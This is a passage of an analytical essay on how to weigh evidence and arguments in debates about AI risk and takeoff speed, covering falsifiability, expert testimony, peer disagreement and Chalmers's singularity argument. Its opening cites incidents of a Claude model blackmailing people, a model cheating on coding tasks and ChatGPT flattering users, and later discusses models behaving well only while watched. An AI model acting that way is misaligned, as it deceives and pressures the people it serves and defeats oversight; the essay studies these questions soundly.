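The book's online supplement does offer six kinds of incident as evidence, including a Claude model blackmailing people, another cheating on coding tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT flattering its users absurdly after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts this. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do all these things, so the list fits a theory of "human drives" better.

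That answer undermines their own charge. If the incidents favour human drives over alien ones, then the alien theory has consequences for present AI, and other incidents could have favoured it. They also write that the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely catch them doing so. But an untestable theory can't have failed a test. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply, S.K., a user of the forum LessWrong, denies that the theory predicts such plots yet, on the grounds that no current model could survive without people or take over, so it would have nothing to gain.

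The two sides are also comparing alien drives with different alternatives. Yudkowsky and Soares are arguing against the view that AI is easy to make nice, and the six incidents do count against that view. But the incidents don't help anyone choose between alien and human drives unless someone says what would distinguish them. S.K. suggests GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which some Claude models shared. Humans have founded stranger cults, though, so a defender of human drives could explain the obsession too. "Alien" is no better defined, because Yudkowsky and Soares don't say which kinds of bad behaviour would have been too human to support their view. Each side could fix this by listing, before the next models come out, some behaviour that would count against its view.

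Yudkowsky and Soares add that friendly behaviour is very weak evidence of friendly motives, because companies train their models to sound friendly. Whether they can consistently treat misbehaviour as strong evidence and its absence as weak depends on how common they expected misbehaviour to be, as these invented figures show.

| Chance of such incidents if drives are alien | Chance if AI is easy to make nice | If they happen, odds for "alien" | If they don't, odds for "nice" |
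|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 4 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 90% | 30% | 3 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

Someone who thought incidents were unlikely even if AIs' drives are alien has little reason to change their mind when none occur. But Yudkowsky and Soares write that the incidents look "just like" what their theory predicts, which suggests they would put the probability of such incidents nearer 90% if the drives are alien. If so, they should accept that several years without such incidents would be strong evidence against their theory.

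### Explaining the evidence afterwards

A more serious charge is that the pessimists explain events only after they happen. Barnett and colleagues write that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models, or that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had been compatible with this all along. They illustrate the problem with a coworker who brings cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody takes that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

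Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, had already answered a similar charge with a story about a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The scheme's spokesman boasts that everyone who withdrew after two years got back 144% of what they put in. He calls the suspicion of fraud unfalsifiable because his critic won't say whether the scheme will collapse within the next two years. The critic replies that honesty and fraud are both theories about something nobody has observed, and that the payments fit either. A belief also isn't better just because it is easier to refute. A single toss could disprove the claim that a coin found in the street always lands heads, but it is more sensible to think the coin is fair.

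All this is correct, but the payments are still some evidence of honesty. Suppose a fraud has a 50% chance of collapsing within two years, a figure the critic uses at one point, and an honest fund is certain to pay. Then every two years of payments favour honesty by two to one, and ten years favour it by 32 to one. Similarly, a year of well-behaved chatbots counts against Yudkowsky and Soares only to the extent that they expected trouble that year. If they think AI will behave until it can win, they expected a quiet year just as the optimists did, so that year is almost no evidence about who is right.

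The two stories differ mainly in what the listener knows beforehand. Hardly any of the thousands of coworkers we have met were poisoners, while steady returns of 20% a year are rare enough among honest funds to be suspicious. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent AI. An investor can find out whether a fund is honest by demanding to see its accounts, and AI researchers can do something similar by testing whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

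One test of the pessimists' view is whether they predicted anything in advance. A MIRI employee argued in another forum discussion that MIRI had warned for years about the deception, hacking and pursuit of brittle substitute goals that models now show. He added that its argument never depended on which kind of AI people built. A commenter on the forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues disputed that MIRI deserved credit for this. In a 1998 paper, researchers rewarded a learning program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Specialists therefore knew about such failures before MIRI existed. MIRI's warnings came true, but well-informed optimists could have issued them too. To answer the charge that their view is unfalsifiable, Yudkowsky and Soares would need a prediction about language models that they published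 beforehand and that informed optimists rejected.

### The comparison with theology

Barnett and colleagues use "theology" to mean long chains of abstract reasoning about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, parables in place of definitions, and a stark choice between success and extinction. They don't apply the word to every false belief. For example, they wouldn't call belief in a flat earth theological, because it starts from observations, even if people badly misread them.

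The resemblance is real but doesn't show that the reasoning is bad. Good's argument was also about a machine that didn't exist, and Chalmers could still write out the argument's premises for others to attack. One commenter on the essay pointed out that an argument about a future danger doesn't fail merely because the danger hasn't appeared yet. Barnett and colleagues go on to dispute the book's premises, which they could hardly do if it were beyond argument. Their complaint about parables is stronger, since a reader who can't extract a premise from a story can't test it.

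Another commenter thought the critics should have answered a better version of the argument, in which AI needn't be alien because a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness would be dangerous enough. Someone replied that this was a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would reject. Critics who want to know whether AI is dangerous should consider it. But defenders who drop a premise should say so, because otherwise they can dismiss any refutation as addressing a version that nobody holds.

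### Can the endpoint be clearer than the path?

Pessimists who make few near-term predictions defend themselves mainly by arguing that people can sometimes foresee an outcome without foreseeing how it will come about. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* illustrates this with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky plays too badly to guess Kasparov's next move. He would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position, because in both cases he would look for the best move he could find. His belief in Kasparov's skill is still more than disguised ignorance, because he can use it to predict who will probably win.

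Chess ratings show how much a belief like this can predict. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a grandmaster rated 2500 against a novice rated 1000, this comes to 0.9998. You can calculate it without foreseeing any moves, but you need the ratings, which come from the results of past games. Similarly, nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 2^−60, or about one in a billion billion. Physicists know this because they have measured the decay of enormous numbers of atoms.

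No takeoff has ever happened, so people use other evidence in place of past results. AI has overtaken the best humans at chess and Go and then kept improving, which is decent evidence about tasks where a computer can check the answers, but weak evidence about everything else. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues suggested human evolution: early humans were cleverer than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until one more step in intelligence let *Homo sapiens* cause havoc across the globe. That is only one case, and Christiano has given reasons to think it a poor guide to AI. Others compare superintelligence to flight. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people could fly because birds do, and he was right, but about 400 years early. Human brains likewise prove that intelligence is physically possible, and they are unlikely to be the best possible, but they don't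 show when superintelligence might arrive.

The chess argument has a more basic limit when people apply it to takeoff. It justifies predicting the result of a game without predicting the moves, but "takeoff will be fast" is a claim about the moves. Someone could be certain that superintelligence will arrive and would defeat humanity in a conflict, and still have no idea whether takeoff will last a week or 30 years. So people who say only that superintelligence is coming can use the argument to excuse their lack of early predictions, but people who also say how fast takeoff will be can't.

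Experts who can predict an endpoint can usually predict something about the path too. A spectator who can't predict a grandmaster's moves against a novice can still predict that the novice will be losing by move 30. Climate scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast that of 2040, even though they can't forecast the weather two months ahead. A commenter under *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that people who are sure a pinball will end up at the bottom also know it will move downwards from almost any position, but run through those steps too quickly to notice. For a fast takeoff driven by AI research, the equivalent prediction is that each doubling of software quality will take less time than the last, which researchers can begin to measure long before the end.

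Even Yudkowsky's belief that the path is hard to predict has a testable consequence. If he is right, gradualists who make confident, detailed forecasts should be wrong more often than they expect. Suppose they give each of 20 unrelated events a 90% chance and only 12 happen. If their probabilities were right, the chance of so few would be less than one in 2,000. His defenders say that during the largely failed search for bets in 2021, he offered to bet against a collection of Christiano's forecasts in this way. A critic objected that Christiano would have had to do all the work of being specific. That is true, but someone who claims to know more about the path should be able to make more specific forecasts about it.

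### The same signs among gradualists and sceptics

Gradualists can protect their view by changing the time scale. If a test score jumps from 10 to 60 in a month, the jump is obvious on a monthly chart but disappears on a chart with one point per decade. Measuring the jump in years of earlier progress makes it harder to hide. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year, a 50-point jump is five years' progress in a month, whatever the chart's scale.

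Defenders of a view can also redraw the boundaries of a field. In the 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating AlphaGo's jump, and that rapid progress at Go had been possible because people had invested so little in it before. This may well be true, but a gradualist can offer the same explanation after almost any breakthrough, since surprises tend to come from directions that few people were exploring. A forum critic told Christiano that if a small group achieved a fast takeoff with some "Technology X", a gradualist could say that AI had been a crowded field but Technology X had not.

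Christiano replied by saying what would count against his view. He thinks a neglected technology rarely makes a sudden leap past the best existing way of doing something people care a lot about, even something as broad as making money. He expects large investment to reach a new technology well before it overtakes the old one, which critics can check against spending figures. One exception wouldn't refute a claim that something is rare, but several within AI would seriously damage it.

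Sceptics are more likely to withdraw a milestone once AI reaches it. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he said he had realised that chess doesn't require thought. This revision was fair because he admitted he had been wrong about chess. Many people never admit such a mistake because they forget what they used to believe. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, writes that many people are very confident about AI's future and would have been just as confident five years earlier.

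A sceptic who withdraws a milestone because success at the task is not evidence of intelligence must also accept that AI's earlier failure at it was not evidence against intelligence. For example, a sceptic who once cited AI's weakness at mathematics as evidence against superintelligence must now either become less sceptical or admit that the weakness was never good evidence.

Some sceptics rely on logic instead of milestones. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* argues that scientific progress, which *AI 2027* forecasts, is logically impossible to predict, because nobody can predict an idea before someone has it. On this view, a forecast that came true would be luck, so no record of successful forecasts could count against the view. But a forecaster can estimate how often new ideas will come without knowing what they will be, just as an insurer can predict the number of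 house fires without knowing which houses will burn. The argument would also rule out the forecast that AI research will stall.

### When a view has no early test

Some views can't be tested until it is too late to matter, though they may still be true. One forum commenter suggested being suspicious of high confidence in a claim that nobody can check in practice. A critic who calls a view unfalsifiable can still write out its premises and examine them one at a time.

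Examining the arguments for a view takes more work than calling it implausible, and critics often avoid doing so. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* cites Hanson's observation that small groups with unusual beliefs develop their own language, which sceptical outsiders don't bother to learn. According to Hanson, the outsiders then object that the belief is implausible in general, without addressing the specific arguments for it.

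The case that Yudkowsky and Soares make needs roughly four premises.

| Premise | What researchers could do now |
|---|---|
| Developers don't reliably get the goals they train for | Train models towards a known goal and see what they pursue in unfamiliar situations |
| Good behaviour won't last once AI can get away with bad behaviour | Compare how models act when they do and don't think someone is watching |
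| Safety methods that work on weak AI will fail on much stronger AI | Apply the methods from one generation of models, unchanged, to the next |
| A superintelligent AI that wanted to defeat humanity would succeed | Nothing direct |

Experiments could address the two sides' disagreement about the first premise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which produced humans who love ice cream, a taste that would have been hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only genes, while training adjusts every connection in a network, so training should shape an AI's motives much more precisely. A commenter objects that developers steer all those connections with a scoring rule simple enough to fit into DNA, so their control is crude.

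Takeoff speed matters for the premise about safety methods. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to spend a long time in a middle range, where it is roughly as hard to control as Microsoft but no more able to take over the world, so people can find and correct problems. They point out that repeated patching has made language models far more controllable since GPT-1. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a parable in which captive dragons will roast their captors once fully grown, however quickly they grew. S.K. points to *AI 2027*, in which a company builds one version after another and still fails to notice that one of them has the wrong goals. Neither the parable nor the scenario can show that such a failure is likely. The success of patching is evidence, but it comes from systems that couldn't resist being patched. The premise would look weaker if old methods kept working unchanged on each new generation,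 and a gradual takeoff would provide more generations to test them on.

Such tests can greatly change how much support the argument gives its conclusion. If someone thinks each of the four premises is 80% likely, given that the others are true, there is a 41% chance that all four are true. A result that cut one premise to 40% would reduce this to 20%. That would remove much of the support for the conclusion without proving it false, since AI might be dangerous for some other reason. If instead the three testable premises all rose to 95%, the chance that all four are true would be 69%. Further tests of those three could never raise it above 80%, because the untestable premise would still be only 80% likely.

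## How much an assertion without a reason should count

When nobody can test a claim in time, people often just say what they believe. If someone says "I think takeoff will be slow," an opponent can agree that the speaker thinks so without reconsidering their own view. If the opponent replies "I think it will be fast," a listener who trusts them equally has no more reason to favor either view than before, because neither has offered a premise that the other could accept or deny. If the first statement were enough to change the opponent's mind, the reply would also be enough to change the first speaker's.

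### Assertion, repetition and begging the question

People often follow a bare assertion with something that looks like a reason but isn't one. Sometimes it only restates the assertion. In "Takeoff will be fast, because once AI gets going it will leave us behind in no time", the words after "because" just repeat that takeoff will be fast.

In technical writing, it is harder to notice when an author repeats a claim instead of supporting it. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in its ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers responds to the worry that returns might diminish by saying that 10% increases are, if anything, likely to lead to increases of well over 10% in the next generation. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against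 the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that this restates the thesis. He is right about that sentence, though Chalmers's next one gives an example. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's suggestion that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence. It might, but a doubter needs a reason to think such an insight is likely.

Begging the question means offering a premise that nobody would accept without already accepting the conclusion. A believer in fast takeoff does this by saying, "A chip shortage won't hold AI back, because by then AI will be intelligent enough to get round it." This assumes that AI will become that intelligent despite the shortage. A gradualist does it by saying, "Takeoff will be gradual, because every technology develops gradually." This assumes that AI won't be an exception, which is the point in dispute. The gradualist could instead list past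 technologies and explain why AI resembles them. Both original arguments are logically valid, and one of the conclusions may be true, but neither argument can persuade anyone who doubts its conclusion.

Relying on an undefended assumption doesn't always beg the question. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, notes, crediting David Hume, that we can't defend every way of forming beliefs without circularity. We can still think that someone who expects the opposite of every past pattern is less rational than we are. So a forecaster who extends a trend isn't begging the question just by assuming that trends sometimes continue. But if a critic gives a reason why this trend will stop, the forecaster has to answer it.

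### What someone's word is worth

An assertion without a reason can still be evidence. The philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that hearing someone say something gives us some reason to believe it, even if we know nothing about the speaker. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that what we do know about the speaker can matter far more. Suppose you are in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone describes the passing traffic. You might reasonably believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded. Burge and Foley's principle also can't settle a disagreement between two speakers, since it gives us some reason to believe each of them.

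An assertion is evidence for a claim if the speaker is more likely to make it when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a speaker has an 80% chance of saying "takeoff will be fast" if it will be, and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 4 to 1, so a listener who began at 50% should move to 80%, and one who began at 10% should move to 31%. Only the ratio matters, so someone who rarely comments, with chances of 8% and 2%, provides just as much evidence. If a speaker has a 95% chance of saying it either way, their assertion provides no evidence, however confident they sound. If two equally reliable speakers disagree about whether takeoff will be fast or gradual, their assertions cancel out.

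If the first speaker repeats the claim the next day, the listener learns nothing, because the speaker would have repeated it whether or not it was true. Repeating it after an important new report can be evidence. If the speaker had a 90% chance of standing by a true claim after the report and a 50% chance of standing by a false one, the repetition multiplies the listener's odds that the claim is true by 1.8.

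Other people's agreement adds little if they all rely on the same source. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and uses likelihood ratios to show that their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. The same is true of a follower who adopts only 40% of the guru's opinions, if they are just as likely to adopt a false one as a true one. A follower's agreement adds something only if the follower has some chance of noticing when the guru is wrong.

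| Who agrees with a speaker whose word is worth 4 to 1 | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Nobody else | 4 to 1 |
| Nine people who would agree whether or not the claim was true | 4 to 1 |
| Nine people who each have a separate 5% chance of spotting the error if it is false | About 6 to 1 |
| Nine equally reliable people who reached the same view independently | About a million to 1 |

Simply counting expert opinions can be very misleading. In one survey, 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. If each answer were independent and counted as 4 to 1 evidence for the view it expressed, the 21 extra answers would favour the majority by about four trillion to one. Nobody should be that sure about something no one has observed, so either each answer is much weaker evidence than 4 to 1, or the experts have influenced one another and read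 the same things. Goldman thinks shared influences are so common within a field that a layperson shouldn't assume independence.

Scott Alexander writes in *My AI Opinions* that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timelines and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. A reader who counts Alexander and Lifland as two votes for later dates is therefore largely counting Lifland twice. But Alexander also gives reasons a reader can examine. He thinks there is an even chance that AI will take less than four years to go from doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs to clearly surpassing the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He argues that in many fields AI went from below a child's level to an expert's in a few years, and that the gap between experts and geniuses is smaller.

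Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about followers isn't always true. One possible exception is a listener who doesn't know how good the guru is. Suppose the listener thinks the guru is equally likely to be a good judge, whose word is worth 4 to 1, or to be guessing, with a 50% chance of making the claim whether or not it is true. The guru's word is then worth only 65 to 35, or 1.9 to 1. If people who are good at choosing experts have chosen this guru, the listener can become more confident that the guru is a good judge. But no number of followers can raise the ratio above 4 to 1 unless some of them have also checked the claim.

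### How a layperson can judge experts

A layperson can try to settle a question personally or work out which experts to trust. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, which challenges Goldman's approach, accepts that the first option is "extremely unpromising" because experts' training gives them a large advantage. For the second, Goldman suggests that laypeople look at the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, and the experts' qualifications, interests and track records.

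Arguments can help even a listener who can't judge the premises. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, since people can learn to debate well without knowing the subject. Sometimes the evidence isn't available. Outsiders can't see the redacted material behind METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic, so they have to judge METR's reliability instead.

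An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did. An AI executive may similarly gain if investors believe progress will be fast. Suppose the executive has a 90% chance of predicting a fast takeoff if one is coming and a 60% chance if it isn't. The prediction then multiplies the odds of a fast takeoff by only 1.5 (90 ÷ 60). But if the same executive says takeoff will not be fast, that multiplies the odds against it by 4 (40 ÷ 10), because the statement goes against the executive's interest. This calculation is less useful if the interests conflict, as when a company wants investors to think its AI is powerful and regulators to think it is safe.

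A person's qualifications add little support to a claim about takeoff made without a reason. An AI researcher may know how to train models and an economist may know why growth slows, but nobody has studied an actual takeoff.

### Does anyone have a track record on takeoff?

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of expertise, because a layperson can often check an answer that only an expert could have worked out beforehand. Few of us can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will see whether astronomers were right. Astronomers have also predicted many earlier eclipses.

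There have been no earlier takeoffs, so nobody has a track record of predicting how long one lasts. Alexander says he doesn't know how fast recursive self-improvement will go, and doubts that anyone else does. The famous early forecasts were about when advanced AI would arrive. Good's date of 2000 and Yudkowsky's of 2021 have passed. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Even if Kurzweil is right, that will show little about whether the next stage will take weeks or decades.

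Forecasters like Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Christiano have track records on related questions, such as how much AI would speed up research in 2026, but those questions are about the lead-up to takeoff rather than how long it would last.

A good record can also be luck. If 100 people guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right. Goldman points out that success is more impressive when there were many possible answers, as when engineers found a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon. The question "Fast or gradual?" has only two answers, so it is much easier to get right by guessing than the size of next year's research speedup to within a tenth.

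### When equals disagree

Suppose a believer in fast takeoff gives it an 80% chance and a gradualist gives it 20%. They have read the same evidence, and each thinks the other is just as good at judging it. Philosophers disagree about whether learning of their disagreement should make them change their estimates.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that an assertion should count even without a reason if it comes from someone you consider your equal. On his "equal weight view", you should give that person's opinion as much weight as your own. He imagines you and a friend judging a long series of horse races, with no way to check who won. If you were 70% sure that you were right each time you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would think you had been right about 70 times. You would conclude that you were the better judge just from comparing your friend's answers with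 your own.

Christensen reaches a similar conclusion using the example of two friends who work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they have been right equally often in the past, he argues, each should think the two answers about equally likely. He applies the same reasoning to judgements. Two doctors agree on all the facts about a patient, but one is 65% confident in a simpler theory of the illness, which calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 65% confident in a theory that fits the data better. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order the treatment while admitting that the other's opinion was equally reasonable. Someone who would support an expensive pause in AI development at 65% confidence but not at 35% is in much the same position.

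Suppose you and a friend each work out what one person owes on a modest bill, and you get $28 while your friend gets $280. Elga's equal weight view allows you to favour your own answer, because you would have said beforehand that a friend whose answer looked absurd was probably wrong. But if each of you finds the other's answer absurd, and in past disputes like this sometimes you were right and sometimes your friend was, the two answers get equal weight again. Believers in fast takeoff and gradualists who call each other's forecasts ridiculous can't both use this exception.

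Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view. He grants that if your thermometer reads 68 degrees and an equally reliable one reads 72, you should trust neither more than the other. But people reason from evidence, and Kelly thinks the quality of their reasoning matters as well as their opinions. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of a fast takeoff. The gradualist reasons carefully and reaches 20%, while the believer reasons carelessly and reaches 80%. Splitting the difference moves both to 50%, which gives careless reasoning as much influence as careful reasoning. On Kelly's "total evidence view", both should consider the original evidence and their disagreement, so the gradualist may move less than the believer.

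He also thinks that evidence sometimes permits a range of opinions. If 70% and a slightly lower figure are both reasonable, and two people knew this all along, he sees no reason for either to change their estimate when they meet. This seems plausible for small differences, but it would be hard to extend to a disagreement between 20% and 80%.

Kelly's advice is hard to follow because careless believers also feel careful. Elga's is easier to follow but seems to leave people with no firm opinion on anything controversial, though Elga denies this. One way to avoid that result is to say that someone who is wrong about chips, returns to research and the history of technology isn't your equal on takeoff. That may be true, but both sides can say it, and anyone who says it about every critic will never have to listen to any of them. Comparing the two sides' records on smaller questions is a fairer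 way to decide who counts as an equal.

The equal weight view also faces a problem when applied to itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that able philosophers reject the view, so those who accept it ought to become less confident in it. Christensen accepted this in an interview with 3:16 AM, but joked that he was probably still a bit more confident in the view than it allowed.

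### What Aumann's theorem requires

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, each update them perfectly on their own evidence, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities for a claim, those probabilities must be equal. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. People sometimes quote the theorem as though it prohibited all disagreement.

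For example, suppose two people both start at 50% for fast takeoff. Each then privately reads a different, independent study that favours either fast or gradual takeoff by 4 to 1. Both know this is the arrangement. If each announces a probability of 80%, each can infer that the other's study also favoured fast takeoff, so the odds become 16 to 1 and both move to 94%. If one had announced 80% and the other 20%, both would have moved back to 50%.

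The theorem doesn't require people to reveal their evidence or meet halfway. In the example, both people ended up with figures higher than either had announced. Sharing the numbers was enough only because each person knew exactly what the other's number could mean.

Real people start with different probabilities, make mistakes and doubt one another's honesty. If a believer and a gradualist still disagree after a long discussion, at least one of Aumann's conditions doesn't hold. But the theorem doesn't show which person is at fault, so neither can use it to demand that the other give way.

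### What an argument adds

If two people had both said 80% because they had read the same study, the right answer would have been 80%, not 94%. A listener who hears only their numbers can't tell these cases apart, but one who hears their reasons can. Reasons also make it less important whether the listener trusts the speaker. Someone who thinks Chalmers is a poor judge of technology can still check his argument, which he sets out more fully as follows:

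1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any human within decades.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be superintelligence within decades.
4. So there will be superintelligence within centuries.

Each line carries the condition that no disaster, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

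| Premise | Chalmers's main reasons | What people can test | Where critics attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | The brain is a machine that people could eventually simulate, and evolution produced intelligence without any foresight | Whether AI matches people across a wide range of tasks | The brain may be too complex to simulate, and evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky |
| AI beyond any human | People can probably improve whatever method produces human-level AI | Whether existing methods take AI past the best humans | People may need to understand their own minds completely before they can design better ones |
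| Superintelligence | More intelligent systems can design proportionately more intelligent successors | Whether gains have kept their size so far | Returns may diminish, methods may reach their limits, and intelligence may not bring design ability |

We can argue about whether evolution was lucky, but we can't test it. If intelligence had evolved on just one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about it would still live on such a planet, so our existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. But the first premise no longer depends much on that argument, because developers have made great progress with machine learning, another route Chalmers mentioned, and they can test their systems directly.

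The computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked the last premise of Chalmers's argument on the grounds that no method can be extended for ever. In a reply to 26 commentators, Chalmers pointed out that the step from human-level AI to AI beyond any human needs only a small extension of whatever method came before. For the last premise, he relies instead on more intelligent systems finding new methods. AI has already surpassed the best humans at chess and Go, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. People can find out by trying whether the same methods will take AI past the best humans at most other kinds of thinking.

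The last premise is the hardest to test and matters most for an explosion. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th will be over 100 times as intelligent as the AI that started the series. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain will never exceed about 21%. The proportionality thesis rules out this second pattern, so Chalmers needs evidence for the thesis. His example is that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important.

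Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries were still left to make. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections are good. The first also applies to measurements of the returns to AI research today, because high returns now don't guarantee high returns 20 generations later.

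Thorstad's evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites a finding that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. There were 21 or 22 doublings in those years, so each needed only about 14% more research than the last. If every doubling had also made the researchers twice as fast, progress would have accelerated sharply despite the growing difficulty.

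Thorstad can reply that twice as many transistors don't make a machine twice as intelligent. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers himself warned that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. Both need to say which scale matters for designing AI.

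A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks tested the argument another way. A "superteacher" would be better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including teaching teachers, and so could produce even better teachers and start a "teaching explosion", which hardly anyone expects. Chalmers suggests that we may not be able to train a superteacher at all, and that the limits of the human brain would soon bring diminishing returns. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but not this one has to explain why designing AI is different, perhaps because designers can change the machine itself while teachers have to work with the brains their pupils already have.

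Critics may not address an argument's premises even when they are written out. Chalmers counted seven wholehearted sceptics among the 26 commentators, and thought four of them had expressed their doubts without really engaging with his arguments. He was mildly disappointed that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he considered the key issue. Thorstad focused on it ten years later, and could quote the two sentences he thought were wrong.

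## How to decide who owes the next argument

Thorstad thought Chalmers had given too little support for the proportionality thesis, while Chalmers was disappointed that his critics had ignored it. In effect, each thought the other side owed an argument. The burden of argument is the duty to give reasons next. If the side with this burden gives none, the other side is entitled to keep its view.

*Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988) applies the legal principle "He who asserts must prove" to ordinary discussion. Someone who only doubts a claim has asserted nothing, so they owe no argument. But "takeoff will be gradual" and "nothing unusual will happen" are both assertions. If one person says that takeoff will be fast and another says that it will be gradual, both owe reasons, whereas if the second person says only "I'm not convinced", only the first does.

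Doubters often give up this advantage without noticing. Walton, borrowing from the nineteenth-century writer Richard Whately, compares them to an army that could easily hold its fort but marches out into the open and loses. A sceptic who says only "you haven't shown that takeoff will be fast" doesn't need to supply evidence, but one who adds "and it never will be" has made a claim that needs evidence too.

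### How the duty passes from one side to the other

The law assigns the burden of proof before a trial, setting out which side must prove what, and how convincingly. Prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. If the evidence is unclear, the court must still reach a verdict, and the side with the burden loses. Arguments about takeoff have no such rules, and they can end with both sides still unsure.

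*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Macagno and Walton, 2010) separates the duty to establish a claim, which lasts for the whole discussion, from the duty to answer the latest point, which moves back and forth. Suppose a believer says that takeoff will be fast and cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. A sceptic who answers "you have no evidence" has ignored that finding. A better answer is that a shortage of chips will stop the pace from rising further. The believer then has to explain why chips will be plentiful, or why better software can make up for them. Throughout the discussion, the believer has to show that takeoff will be fast, and the sceptic doesn't have to show that it will be gradual.

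The philosopher Nicholas Rescher assigns the lasting burden of proof to whoever starts the discussion. As Walton reports his analysis, we should presume that a claim is false until the person who made it has met that burden. This is a workable way to run a debate, but it would be a strange guide to belief, because whether we presumed fast takeoff or gradual takeoff to be false would depend on which side spoke first.

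*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* avoids this problem by distinguishing having evidence from providing it. Anyone with a view about takeoff needs enough evidence for it, and can't pass this requirement to an opponent. Only the duty to provide evidence at a given point in the discussion can shift from one side to the other. A gradualist who has just made a good argument may wait for a reply, but that doesn't make gradualism the view people should hold if no reply comes.

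### Three maxims

The writer Christopher Hitchens said that what can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence. He was right if "dismiss" means declining to accept a claim, or declining to take the time to refute it. If a stranger says that takeoff will last six days and gives no reason, a listener with no opinion can remain undecided. But some people use "dismiss" to mean "deny". "Takeoff won't last six days" is also an assertion, so anyone can dismiss it too if it comes without evidence. The maxim also stops applying once someone offers an argument, even a bad one, because a critic then has to say what is wrong with it.

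Concluding that a claim is false because nobody has proved it is traditionally called the argument from ignorance. Walton points out that it isn't always a fallacy. If the FBI investigates Bob thoroughly and finds no sign that he is a Soviet spy, it can reasonably conclude, at least for now, that he isn't one. Suppose the FBI exposes 90% of the spies it investigates and never accuses an innocent person. Finding nothing then favours Bob's innocence by 100 to 10. If it exposed only 5%, finding nothing would barely favour his innocence, by 100 to 95. The absence of a fast takeoff so far is similarly weak evidence against one, since few believers expected it before AI could do most AI research.

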